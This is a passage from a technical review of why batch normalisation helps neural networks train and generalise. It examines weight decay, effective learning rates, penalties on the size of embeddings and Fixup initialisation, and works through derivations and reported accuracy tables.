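Second, the remaining penalty becomes an L^1 norm. Multiplying γ and β by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the unit's contribution to the output unchanged. Suppose that √(γ² + β²) = 4 and v = 1. The penalty is λ(16 + 1)/2 = 8.5λ. Halving γ and β and doubling v reduces it to λ(4 + 4)/2 = 4λ, the lowest possible value. This minimum equals λ times the product of the two original sizes. If we fix γ² + β² = 1 by convention, each unit's minimum penalty is λ|v|, and the total is λ times the L^1 norm of the output weights.

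Third, Ergen and colleagues remove the nonlinearity. A ReLU unit is active on some training examples and inactive on the rest, and only finitely many such patterns are possible. Within one pattern the unit is linear. Giving each pattern i its own pair of linear models, with coefficients s_i and s_i′, leads to the convex problem

minimise ½‖Σ D_i U′(s_i − s_i′) − y‖² + λ Σ (‖s_i‖ + ‖s_i′‖)

where y is the vector of labels and D_i keeps the active examples and sets the others to zero. Additional constraints make each model agree with its pattern. The matrix U′ contains the whitened training data, which means that the features are centred, uncorrelated and equal in size, together with a constant column. The penalty is a group lasso, a sum of L^2 norms that tends to set whole groups of coefficients to zero, as an L^1 penalty does with single ones.

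The factor λ in this problem is the weight decay coefficient. If λ = 0, the penalty disappears and BN does not add another. The corresponding problem for a network without BN also has a group penalty, but uses the raw data instead of U′. BN therefore changes what the penalty measures. Because the columns of U′ are uncorrelated and have length 1, ‖s_i‖ equals the length of U′s_i, the vector of the linear model's outputs over the training set. Without BN, a feature that barely varies needs large weights to have any influence, so weight decay discourages its use. After whitening, weight decay penalises that feature no more than any other.

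A special case shows how little BN alone restrains the network. Ergen and colleagues solve the training problem exactly when there are at least as many input features as training examples and no example's inputs are a linear combination of the others'. Suppose the vector of positive labels has Euclidean length 10. With λ = 1, the optimal output weight for these labels is 10 − 1 = 9, and the network predicts nine-tenths of each of them. With λ = 0, the network reproduces every label exactly, including any errors.

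The theory uses statistics from the full training set, so it leaves out batch noise. It also leaves out an effect of gradient descent that Ergen and colleagues found to be important. They used SGD to train a BN network on CIFAR-10 and an equivalent model on whitened data. The two have the same optimum and the same norm penalty, so the penalty cannot explain why the whitened model overfitted much more. They argue that gradient descent on the original data first learns the directions in which the data vary most. An update along a direction with singular value s (a measure of how much the data vary in that direction) is s² times as large as in the whitened model. When they kept only the 215 directions with the largest singular values, out of 3,072, the convex model matched the BN network on CIFAR-10.

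### Why an L^2 penalty cannot simplify the function

The step that removes the incoming weights from Ergen and colleagues' penalty is also the main objection to the weight-size view. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, set it out in a few lines of algebra. Let L(w) be the unpenalised loss as a function of the weights in front of a BN layer. By scale invariance, for any positive number α,

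L(αw) = L(w)

Adding the penalty λ‖w‖² gives

L(αw) + λ‖αw‖² = L(w) + λα²‖w‖²

A small enough α makes the penalty as small as we like, however complicated the function. The penalised loss has no minimum with respect to these weights, because shrinking them always lowers the loss.

The length of w does affect training, because the gradient depends on it:

∇L(αw) = ∇L(w)/α

Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so a plain SGD step is twice as long. It also means that a step of any given length turns the weight vector through about twice the angle. Each update therefore changes the direction of the weights about four times as much, which is why the effective learning rate under plain SGD is η/‖w‖².

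If w = (3, 4) and η = 0.1, the length of w is 5 and the effective learning rate is 0.1/25 = 0.004. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is always at right angles to w, because moving along w does not change the loss. If the gradient here is (0.8, −0.6), the next weights are (2.92, 4.06), and the direction turns by about 1.1 degrees. Halving the original weights to (1.5, 2) leaves the function unchanged and reduces the squared L^2 norm from 25 to 6.25, but it raises the effective learning rate to 0.1/6.25 = 0.016. The gradient doubles to (1.6, −1.2), so the next weights are (1.34, 2.12), and the direction turns by about 4.6 degrees.

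The same cancellation affects a smaller argument for the weight-size view. *Theoretical Insight into Batch Normalization* (Annamalai and Thakur, 2022) considers a single linear unit whose inputs contain noise of variance σ². The noise adds σ²‖w‖² to the average squared error, which acts as an L^2 penalty. With BN, if the inputs have equal variance s² before the noise is added, this term becomes γ²σ²/(s² + σ²). Annamalai and Thakur interpret this as BN automatically adjusting the strength of the regularisation to the data. But the new term does not contain ‖w‖, so it penalises only the scale parameter γ.

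### How weight decay sets the step size

The example also shows why a BN network trained without weight decay slows down. Each gradient step is at right angles to w, so it makes w longer. In the first case above, the squared length grows from 25 to 25.01. Over many steps this growth can reduce the effective learning rate considerably. Weight decay counteracts the growth by shrinking w slightly at each step.

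The two effects balance when

2ηλ‖w‖² ≈ η²G²/‖w‖²

where G is the length the gradient would have if w had length 1. In the example G = 5, and λ = 0.002 keeps the length of w at 5, because decay removes about 0.01 from the squared length at each step and the gradient adds 0.01. In general, ‖w‖ settles in proportion to the fourth root of η/λ, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). A λ sixteen times as large would halve the weights and quadruple the effective learning rate. van Laarhoven printed this last result as √(η/λ), but the paper's own formula for the weight norm gives √(ηλ), which also fits its finding that the best learning rate under SGD is proportional to 1/λ.

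van Laarhoven tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a BN network of four convolutional layers, varying η and λ together. Test error was roughly constant along lines of equal effective learning rate, so that doubling λ had about the same effect as doubling η. In another experiment, van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, which stops λ from influencing the step size through the weight norm. The effect of λ almost disappeared, and test error rose only when λ was very large. Even that exception involves the step size, because shrinking the weights just before resetting their length makes the gradient step larger in proportion.

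Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested the explanation more directly. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 without weight decay. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they rescaled every convolutional layer's weights to match the layer's norm at the same point in a second run that used weight decay. Rescaling does not change the network's predictions, but it gives the first network the effective learning rate of the second. The rescaling closed almost the entire gap in test accuracy, and adding weight decay to the final layer closed the rest.

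The final layer is the only one without BN in these networks, so it is the only layer where decay could limit the function in the traditional way. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied decay to that layer alone, it made no noticeable difference. Most of the benefit came from decay on the layers with BN. They also measured the effective learning rate of the first layer. Without decay, it fell to a tenth of its initial value within 50 epochs, while with decay it stayed roughly constant between the scheduled reductions.

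These experiments show that the step size accounts for the benefit of weight decay in this network, but not why larger steps generalise better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that larger steps increase the noise in SGD, which acts as a regulariser. Their conclusion also depends on the optimiser. For K-FAC, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature, they found that weight decay roughly penalises how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, and this penalty does limit the function the network computes.

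Their accuracy figures also test the prediction that weight decay helps less in a network that already has BN. The table gives their test accuracies, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. VGG16 is an image classifier without skip connections.

| Network and optimiser | No BN, no decay | No BN, decay | BN, no decay | BN, decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SGD | 83.20 | 84.87 | 86.99 | 88.85 |
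| VGG16, Adam | 83.16 | 84.12 | 88.45 | 88.72 |
| ResNet-32, SGD | 85.47 | 86.63 | 86.13 | 90.65 |
| ResNet-32, Adam | 84.43 | 87.54 | 89.46 | 90.61 |

The results with Adam fit the prediction, but those with SGD do not. In the ResNet-32 trained with SGD, weight decay adds 1.16 points without BN and 4.52 with it. BN adds only 0.66 points without weight decay and 4.02 with it, so most of BN's advantage in this network depends on weight decay. The step-size explanation can account for this, because without decay the growing weights slow down the BN network in particular. It may also explain why the optimisers differ, because under Adam the effective learning rate falls in proportion to 1/‖w‖ instead of 1/‖w‖², so growing weights do less harm.

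If the step size is what matters, fixing the norm should work as well as penalising it. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Rescaling*, replaced weight decay with periodically rescaling the weights to length 1. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy with VGG16 was 92.84% with rescaling and 92.49% with weight decay. With ResNet-18, it was 94.88% and 94.51%. The differences between the best settings of each method are small, so the safest reading is that the two methods are about equally good.

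Liu and colleagues also found that weight decay can cause overfitting. Several networks overfitted after epoch 60 when decay continued for all 200 epochs, but not when it stopped at epoch 60. If weight decay worked by limiting capacity, applying it for longer should have reduced overfitting. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the shrinking weights, which kept enlarging the gradients late in training, when the learning rate schedule was meant to shrink the steps.

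### When the balance breaks down

*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) makes the step-size account more precise. It analyses SGD in networks where all the weights are scale-invariant, assuming small steps and gradient noise of equal strength in every direction. The weight norm again settles at a level proportional to the fourth root of η/λ. The direction of the weights keeps fluctuating, and the probability of finding it at a point with training loss L is proportional to e^(−L/T), where the "temperature" T is proportional to √(ηλ). Under these assumptions, λ adds no preference for simpler functions. Raising λ, like raising the learning rate, raises T, so the direction of the weights fluctuates further from the lowest training loss.

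*How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) examines how well networks perform when their trained weights are combined. In scale-invariant networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a larger λ could improve both the accuracy of a single network and the gain from merging, much as a larger learning rate does. A network without scale invariance, which serves as a useful control, showed no such trend.

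The balance between growth and decay isn't always stable, though. Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization and Weight Decay*, trained BN networks for 1,000 epochs at constant learning rates and found that the training loss repeatedly jumped and then fell again. Once a network fits its training data, its gradients become small and weight decay dominates. The weights shrink and the effective learning rate rises until a few very large steps move the network out of the low-loss region. The gradients then become large again, so the weights grow, the steps shrink and the cycle restarts. The cycles disappeared when the researchers held the weight norm fixed.

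*Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) reports a similar instability in a ResNet-50 and in a Transformer with 187 million parameters. Stronger weight decay produced more frequent spikes in the training loss. In small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the spikes appeared with BN or layer normalisation but not without normalisation. The curvature of the loss with respect to scale-invariant weights is proportional to 1/‖w‖², so halving the weights quadruples it and can make a previously safe learning rate too large. Too much decay here makes training unstable, rather than making the network underfit as an ordinary L^2 penalty would.

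Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derive an exact rule for these changes under SGD. At each step, the effective step size (defined almost exactly like the effective learning rate) is multiplied by

B / (1 + r²)

where r is the effective step size times G. The factor B depends only on the learning rate and weight decay. With both constant, B = 1/(1 − ηλ)², which is slightly above 1 and pushes the step size up. The term r² comes from the growth of the weights and pushes it down. In the example with w = (3, 4) and λ = 0.002, B is 1.0004 and r² is 0.0004, so the step size stays the same.

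Amin and colleagues then trained BN networks on CIFAR-10 with learning rate schedules that kept B constant. Accuracy was highest at B = 1, where the falling learning rate exactly offsets the effect of decay, and changing B by 2% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The lower accuracy for B < 1 is unsurprising, because the effect of B compounds at every step. After 1,000 steps at B = 0.98, the effective step size is at most about two billionths of its initial value, and training has practically stopped. Still, the experiment confirms that λ and the learning rate schedule act on these weights together, through the effective step size.

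### Weight normalisation as a test

These results concern what weight decay does in a BN network, but they leave open whether BN's own control of the weight scale explains its benefit. Comparing BN with WN can test this, because WN also cancels the length of each weight vector and has the same effective learning rate, but uses no batch statistics. If either the norm constraint or its effect on the step size were enough to explain BN's advantage, WN should perform about as well.

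In *Comparison of Batch Normalization and Weight Normalization Algorithms*, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each method. WN performed best with the same initial learning rate (0.1) and weight decay (0.0001) as BN. WN trained faster and reached a higher training accuracy, but its test accuracy was about 67%, against about 73% for BN. Neither dropout nor stronger weight decay closed the gap. Gitman and Ginsburg also cite an independent comparison by Shang and co-workers, in which WN methods trailed BN by at least 3 points in deep residual networks.

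WN's higher training accuracy rules out the explanation that it failed to fit the data. Stronger weight decay did not help, which also counts against the idea that BN supplies a missing L^2 penalty. However, WN weights are scale-invariant too, so decay would mostly have changed the step size.

The gap did not appear in a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, where two variants of WN had higher test accuracy than BN and even a network without normalisation came close. Gitman and Ginsburg tuned the weight decay separately for each method. The best value was 0.002 for BN and 0.001 for the two WN variants, while ordinary WN and the network without normalisation used none. If BN were already penalising the weights, it should have needed less weight decay than the others.

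WN differs from BN in more than its lack of batch noise, however. It keeps activations at a steady scale only if the weight vectors within a layer stay nearly orthogonal, and training makes them less so. Gitman and Ginsburg found that the norm of the outputs increased from layer to layer in the WN ResNet-50. A 50-layer linear network with WN diverged within 100 steps at a wide range of learning rates. BN resets the scale of the activations at every layer, so the 6-point gap on ImageNet could come from that as well as from batch noise.

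## The view that batch normalisation limits the size of activations

Dauphin and Cubuk argue that much of the accuracy gain from BN comes from its control over the scale of activations. They focus on the feature embedding, the vector that enters the final layer. In their account, BN keeps this vector from growing too long, so an L^2 penalty on its length should recover much of the benefit in a network without BN.

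Scale invariance is less of an obstacle here than for penalties on the weights. By Summers and Dinneen's argument, decay on the γ and β of the last BN layer before the classifier can regularise, because no normalisation follows that layer.

### From the scale and shift parameters to the embedding

Dauphin and Cubuk consider a network whose last activations pass through BN and then through Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU:

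Swish(u) = u · sigmoid(ρu)

For large positive ρ, Swish is almost the same as ReLU. At ρ = 0 the sigmoid is ½ everywhere, so Swish halves its input. The derivation assumes that ρ is close to 0.

BN's output for feature i has a mean square of γ_i² + β_i², as in the toy unit. Swish halves this output and so divides its mean square by four. Adding up the features gives

E‖Emb‖² ≈ (‖γ‖² + ‖β‖²)/4

where Emb is the embedding and E stands for the average over the data. Multiplying both sides by 4λ gives

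λ‖γ‖² + λ‖β‖² ≈ 4λ E‖Emb‖²

The left side is a weight decay penalty on BN's parameters, and the right side is an L^2 penalty on the embedding. Dauphin and Cubuk print the factor as λ/4 in their main text, but the derivation in their appendix leads to 4λ. The toy unit with γ = 2 and β = 1 also gives 4λ. Halving its outputs reduces their mean square from 5 to 1.25, so a penalty of 5λ on the parameters equals 4λ times 1.25.

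The assumption about ρ is strong. If every Swish unit stayed at ρ = 0, the trained network would compute a linear function of the image, so ρ has to move away from 0 for the network to be much use. Dauphin and Cubuk start ρ at 0 in their CIFAR-10 network. At ρ = 1, the toy unit's mean square after Swish is about 3.8, three times the value in the linear case. ReLU also has a simple formula, but only when β = 0. Kim and colleagues use the fact that ReLU halves the mean square of an activation distributed symmetrically around zero, which would change the factor from 4λ to 2λ.

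For other values of ρ and β there is no fixed factor, so the equivalence with a penalty no longer holds. E‖Emb‖² still cannot exceed ‖γ‖² + ‖β‖², because neither Swish nor ReLU increases the absolute value of its input. Small γ and β therefore guarantee a short embedding on average with either activation function.

BN limits the size of activations only if γ and β stay small. Weight decay can keep them small, but *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) exempts them from it. Dauphin and Cubuk adopt several improvements from that paper in their ImageNet training, but do not specify whether they kept the exemption. They argue that the effect can occur without explicit decay, because SGD tends to favour parameters with small norms. This claim is much looser than the equation, because SGD's tendency has no λ to set its strength. Even without decay, BN prevents the layers below from inflating the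 embedding, which can then grow only through γ and β.

The standard ResNet-50 doesn't quite fit the derivation either, because its last step adds a block's result to the skip connection and applies ReLU, with no BN after the addition. The approximations of Kim and colleagues suggest that the idea carries over. They ignore β and treat the two paths as uncorrelated, and find that each ordinary block halves the sum of the incoming mean square and its own last γ². Applying this to the three blocks at the end of a ResNet-50 gives, for each feature,

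½γ₃² + ¼γ₂² + ⅛(γ₁² + γ_s²)

where γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ belong to the last BN layer of each block and γ_s to the BN layer on the skip path of the first. The size of the embedding still depends only on scale parameters, but on those of four layers instead of one.

Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, put BN after the nonlinearity and remove β, so the mean squared length of the embedding is exactly ‖γ‖². They then apply weight decay to γ and the final layer's weights, and prove a result about the embeddings when the training loss is close to its minimum. For most classes, embeddings of the same class point in almost the same direction, and those of different classes spread evenly apart. The guarantee becomes stronger as λ increases. This supports the claim that decay on γ controls the embedding, but it covers only embeddings of the training data, not accuracy on new data.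 The guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of classes, so for a problem like ImageNet it is far too loose to predict anything.

### Three penalties

Dauphin and Cubuk tested three additions to the loss, each with its own coefficient. Embedding L^2 is the mean squared length of the embedding divided by H, its number of features:

(1/H) E‖Emb‖²

Functional L^2 applies the same formula one step later, to the network's K outputs, one per class, before the network converts them into probabilities:

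(1/K) E‖NN(x)‖²

The standardising loss applies to every intermediate layer, and comes from Collins, Ballé and Shlens (2019), in *Accelerating Training of Deep Neural Networks with a Standardization Loss*. For a layer whose units have means μ_i and variances σ_i², it is

½ Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − log σ_i² − 1)

This measures how far the activations are from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, assuming they are Gaussian. The toy unit, with mean 10 and variance 25, would contribute 60.4. A unit with mean 0 and variance ¼ would contribute 0.32, and training could lower this by making the activations larger. The standardising loss therefore resembles a soft version of BN's constraint, and is not a norm penalty like embedding L^2 and functional L^2, which always favour smaller values.

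Embedding L^2 can be reduced without changing the network's outputs. For example, halving the embedding and doubling the final layer's weights divides the penalty by four. Weight decay on the final layer counteracts this by penalising the larger weights. Dauphin and Cubuk's networks already used well-tuned weight decay, so they in effect tested a joint penalty on the embedding and the final weights. Functional L^2 can't be reduced this way because it depends only on the outputs.

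A rough calculation suggests that BN could supply embedding L^2 at a useful strength. The CIFAR-10 experiments used Wide ResNets, for which a common weight decay is 0.0005. If this decay also applies to γ and β, it adds 0.00025(‖γ‖² + ‖β‖²) to the loss. In the near-linear case this equals 0.001 E‖Emb‖², which for 640 features is embedding L^2 with a coefficient of 0.64. Dauphin and Cubuk's best coefficient on CIFAR-10 was 0.5. The two numbers are only loosely comparable, because they computed the penalty after averaging each feature over the positions in the image, which shrinks the embedding.

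### Fixup as a control for initialisation

Removing BN from a residual network lets activations grow with depth, a problem separate from regularisation. With standard initial weights, each block computes a result with about the same variance as its input, so adding the two doubles the variance. Over the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, the variance grows by a factor of about 65,000. In *Fixup Initialization*, Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) prove that outputs this large force some gradients to be very large at the start of training. Much of BN's benefit may come from improving these starting conditions. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm*, Peerthum and Stamp (2023) tested BN's normalisation and its learned parameters separately in four ResNets, and concluded that BN's success may come mainly from improved weight initialisation.

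Fixup sets the last layer of each block to zero, so each block initially adds nothing to its input. It also sets the classification layer to zero and shrinks the remaining weights inside the blocks, by half for a ResNet-50. It then adds a few scalar multipliers and biases. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma used it to train networks of up to 10,000 layers at BN's learning rate, and after one epoch they were as accurate as networks with BN.

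On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 reached 68.5% accuracy with a standard initialisation, 72.4% with Fixup and 76.4% with BN. The Fixup network had a lower training error than the BN network, so the remaining 4 points are due to overfitting. Fixup is therefore a good baseline for testing penalties, because it removes most of the optimisation problem but leaves a generalisation gap.

Using Fixup as the control also removes part of the effect under study. Dauphin and Cubuk point out that Fixup keeps the embedding and the outputs small at the start of training, whereas with a standard initialisation both grow exponentially with depth. A comparison against Fixup therefore measures only the benefit of limiting activations later in training.

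### How much accuracy the penalties recover

Dauphin and Cubuk trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and on the core training set of SVHN, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All the networks without BN used Fixup. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, except for ImageNet, where it gives validation accuracies. The figures in brackets are shares of BN's gain over the network without BN.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
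|---|---|---|---|
| No BN | 94.9 | 95.5 | 73.1 |
| BN | 96.1 | 96.9 | 75.7 |
| Standardising loss | 95.0 (8%) | not reported | 74.7 (62%) |
| Functional L^2 | 95.5 (50%) | 96.5 (71%) | 76.0 (112%) |
| Embedding L^2 | 95.5 (50%) | 96.5 (71%) | 76.0 (112%) |

The CIFAR-10 and SVHN figures are medians over ten random seeds, and the ImageNet figures are averages over two. The percentages are less exact than they look because BN's gains are small. On CIFAR-10 the reported spread for embedding L^2 is 0.2 points, and a change of that size in its accuracy would move the share from 50% to 33% or 67%, though a true share of 100% would need a much larger change.

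On ImageNet, the reported spread is 0.0 for both BN and embedding L^2, but two runs give little information about random variation. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* includes five runs of a ResNet-50 with BN, whose accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the same variation applies here, the penalty's lead of 0.3 points is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real for this training recipe. However, those five runs averaged 76.4%, better than either of Dauphin and Cubuk's results. Compared with a BN network that accurate, embedding L^2 would have recovered 88% of the gain. The ImageNet result is therefore better read as roughly full recovery than as evidence that the penalty beats BN.

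The penalties did not need a lower learning rate than BN did. On ImageNet the best rate was 0.1 with BN and with either norm penalty, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.1 with BN and 0.2 with functional L^2. BN's tolerance for high learning rates is therefore unlikely to explain the shortfall on CIFAR-10. The best coefficient for embedding L^2 on ImageNet was 1, the top of the range that Dauphin and Cubuk searched, so a stronger penalty might have done slightly better.

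### The embedding or the output

Embedding L^2 and functional L^2 gave the same accuracies, which leaves open whether the size of the embedding or the size of the output matters. To find out which, Dauphin and Cubuk varied the coefficient of each penalty on ImageNet and recorded the accuracy and both norms. Raising the coefficient lowered both norms and improved accuracy.

They then compared these networks with the BN network. When the functional L^2 coefficient was low enough for the output norm to match the BN network's, accuracy was much worse. When the embedding norms matched, accuracies were similar. A BN network evidently has fairly large outputs and a small embedding, so a penalty has to be strong enough to shrink the embedding to that size, even if this makes the outputs smaller than the BN network's.

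This is the most specific evidence for the activation view, because it connects BN to one quantity, not just to a similar accuracy. It is still a correlation, since a higher coefficient changes many things in the network at once. It is also slightly puzzling, because the final layer's weights can compensate for the length of the embedding, so a short embedding does not by itself mean a simpler function. The length may matter during training. The gradient for the final layer's weights is proportional to the embedding, so a long embedding makes that layer learn faster relative to the others. Dauphin and Cubuk did not test this explanation.

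Networks with and without BN at first improved at similar speeds. The gap in accuracy appeared later, as the norms of the embedding and outputs grew much more in the networks without BN. All these networks had weight decay, so ordinary weight decay was not enough to keep the embedding norm small. The timing fits the activation view, though a network that is overfitting for another reason may also produce increasingly large activations as it becomes more confident about its training data.

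### A network with one normalisation layer

If BN helps mainly by controlling the embedding, a single BN layer at the end of the network should provide most of the benefit. Dauphin and Cubuk tested this on a ResNet-50, which normally has about fifty BN layers, by removing them all and putting one before the final averaging step.

Without Fixup, the activations arriving at this layer had a norm of about 180,000 at the start of training. The network would not normally train at a reasonable learning rate, but with the one BN layer it reached 73.8%, slightly more than the 73.1% of the network with Fixup and no BN. With both Fixup and the BN layer, it reached 74.9%. This is 1.8 points more than with Fixup alone, or 69% of the 2.6 points that full BN adds.

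The position of the layer supports the emphasis on the embedding, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the embedding's norm. A BN layer also adds batch noise and makes the weights in front of it scale-invariant, and either could contribute to the 1.8 points. Dauphin and Cubuk did not try a single BN layer elsewhere in the network, which would have shown how much the position matters.

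The result is also lower than the 76.0% of embedding L^2, which acts at nearly the same place. BN fixes the spread of the normalised activations, but γ and β set their final size, whereas the penalty keeps pushing the embedding towards zero. γ and β may have grown too large in the single-layer network, but this is a guess because Dauphin and Cubuk do not report its embedding norm. Full BN reached 75.7%, so the other BN layers contribute 0.8 points that one layer at the end cannot replace.

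### Standardising every layer with a penalty

Collins and colleagues designed the standardising loss to replace BN, not to explain it. They wanted BN's faster training without its dependence on the other examples in the batch. The loss uses batch means and variances only as targets for training and does not normalise anything, so a network trained with it gives the same output for an image whatever else is in the batch.

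Both BN and the standardising loss sped up training on ImageNet. An Inception-v2 without normalisation needed 1,972,000 steps to reach its best accuracy of 69.5%. BN reached that accuracy in 534,000 steps and the standardising loss in 700,000. In a ResNet-50, the two methods trained at 2.3 and 2.2 times the speed of the unnormalised network. MobileNet-v1, a small image classifier, did not train at all without normalisation.

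The standardising loss gave lower final accuracy than BN. At 32 images per processor core, MobileNet-v1 reached 66.6% with the standardising loss and 70.6% with BN. Collins and colleagues also looked for a regularising effect in a small network trained on handwritten digits. A regulariser should give higher accuracy on unseen images at the same classification loss. They saw no such advantage over the network without normalisation, and concluded that most of the gain came from faster training.

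They offered two explanations for the lower final accuracy: they had kept training settings chosen for BN, and the activations started out far from standardised, since the penalty needs many steps to take effect. Dauphin and Cubuk dealt with the second problem by using a version of Fixup. For the ResNet-50, they had to give the last layer of each block small initial weights instead of zeros, probably because the log term in the loss is infinite for a unit that never varies. Even with Fixup, the standardising loss recovered only 62% of BN's gain on ImageNet and almost none of its gain on CIFAR-10.

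The comparison shows that this penalty is a poor substitute for BN, but it is weak evidence about standardisation itself. Dauphin and Cubuk reject the conclusion that BN's control of the intermediate layers matters little for generalisation, and suggest that the optimiser may struggle to balance the standardising loss against the classification loss. They could use only very small coefficients, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ on ImageNet, because larger ones made training diverge at high learning rates. The best ImageNet coefficient was again at the top of the usable range, which fits their suggestion that the penalty was too weak. A fair test would have to measure how close the activations were to standardised at the end of training, and they do not report this.

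### What full recovery and half recovery imply

If embedding L^2 were completely equivalent to batch normalisation, it would recover the full gain on every dataset. It does so on ImageNet, where there are two seeds, but falls short on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where ten seeds make the results more reliable. The evidence against complete equivalence is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. However, the penalty recovers at least half of the gain on all three datasets, which makes it a serious candidate for part of the explanation.

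The difference between the datasets is hard to interpret because Dauphin and Cubuk also used a different architecture for ImageNet and a batch size of 512 instead of 128. BN may have a second regularising effect, perhaps from batch noise, that matters more on small datasets or in small batches. Their experiments did not vary the noise, so they cannot confirm this.

Full recovery on ImageNet is also less convincing because other regularisers give similar results. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma added Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of two images and their labels, to their Fixup ResNet-50. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.0%, closing 90% of the gap to BN's 76.4%. On CIFAR-10, Mixup together with Cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, reduced a Fixup network's error to 2.3%, compared with 2.5% for a BN network trained the same way. Neither method penalises the norm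 of the embedding, yet on CIFAR-10 they closed the gap at least as well as that penalty did. The recovery therefore supports the view that a Fixup network lacks regularisation, but many kinds of regularisation can supply it. The argument that the embedding in particular matters depends more on the matching norms and the single BN layer.

A constraint on the embedding may also work differently from a penalty. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) compares the two on CIFAR-100 without data augmentation. In a ResNet-18, test accuracy was 58.6% with normalised features and 55.3% with regularisation. In a ResNet-50, it was 56.4% and 48.9% respectively. This normalisation gives every image's embedding the same length, whereas BN standardises each feature across images, so the result does not transfer directly to BN. But it suggests one reason why embedding L^2 might perform worse than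 BN on a small dataset, even if the size of the embedding is what matters.

Embedding L^2 can also improve networks that already have BN. Dauphin and Cubuk added it to EfficientNet-B8, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, after removing its dropout. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.2%, while functional L^2 raised it to 85.1%, the same as dropout. These are again averages over two seeds. Dauphin and Cubuk attribute the improvement to BN limiting the embedding only approximately and giving engineers no easy way to set the strength, so an explicit penalty can still help. The gain of 0.9 points is well below the 2.9 points in the ResNet-50 without BN, as expected if the two methods overlap. But EfficientNet-B8 is also a much stronger network with less room for improvement, and Dauphin and Cubuk don't report the direct comparison, which would be embedding L^2 in a ResNet-50 with BN.

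## The view that the benefit comes from easier optimisation

In the penalty views, BN restrains γ, the weights or the activations. BN may instead help by allowing a different kind of training, for example with larger steps, which leads to solutions that do better on unseen data. If so, BN does not act through a norm penalty, and adding one to a network without BN might still raise accuracy but would not reproduce what BN does.

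### Larger learning rates

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck et al. (2018) attribute most of BN's benefit to the higher learning rates it allows. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. With BN, training took 165 epochs from an initial learning rate of 0.1. Without BN, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 epochs and ended at a lower accuracy.

To separate BN from the learning rate, they also trained the BN network at the lower rates. At 0.0001 it did no better on the test images than the network without BN, and the difference between its training and test accuracy was much larger than at 0.1. At 0.003 the results fell in between. Bjorck and colleagues show these accuracies only as curves, but they print the test accuracies, in per cent, for three other normalisers in the same experiment:

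| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | 93.12 | 91.21 | 90.53 | 84.51 |
| Instance normalisation | 92.77 | 90.15 | 88.47 | 81.38 |
| Layer normalisation | 85.40 | 91.68 | 89.46 | 85.10 |

All three compute their statistics within a single image, so they have no batch noise. Group normalisation still gains 8.6 points between the lowest rate and the highest. An improvement of this size therefore doesn't require batch noise or the gamma decay that Luo and colleagues derive from it.

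The proposed link between large steps and generalisation is gradient noise. SGD estimates the gradient from a batch of M examples, so each step has a random error. With learning rate η, the average squared length of this error is at most

η²C/M

where C is the average squared distance between the gradient for one example and the gradient for the whole training set. Raising η from 0.0001 to 0.1 multiplies this bound by a million. The slower run needs a thousand times as many steps to cover the same ground, however, so the accumulated noise differs by a factor of about a thousand. Dividing the batch size by a thousand would have the same effect.

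Bjorck and colleagues argue that this noise keeps training out of sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Flat minima may generalise better because the loss on unseen data is slightly shifted from the training loss, and a small shift changes the loss less where it is flat. The link between flat minima and generalisation is based on earlier work on batch size, which found that large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalisation.

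Weight decay confounds their comparison, because the total shrinkage depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs. This product is 16.5 for the run at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.24 for the run at 0.0001, so weight decay is about 70 times weaker over the slower run. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 with SGD, BN added only 0.66 points without weight decay. The BN network may have lost its advantage at 0.0001 partly because weight decay was so weak.

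### Why large steps fail without BN

Bjorck and colleagues traced the low learning rate to the state of the network before training. Without BN, the initial weights made the network assign almost every image to the same class. Different images then pushed the weights in the same direction, and the gradients were almost a hundred times larger than with BN. With BN, the contributions to a weight's gradient in layer 18 mostly cancelled out, so their absolute values added up to about 250 times the size of their sum. Without BN, this ratio was only 1.7. A large step along such a gradient made the activations grow from layer to layer until the loss exploded. BN stops this growth by resetting the mean and variance at every layer.

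Much of the difficulty of training without batch normalisation at high learning rates comes from the initialisation. After one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0001, the unnormalised network could continue at 0.01, a hundred times higher.

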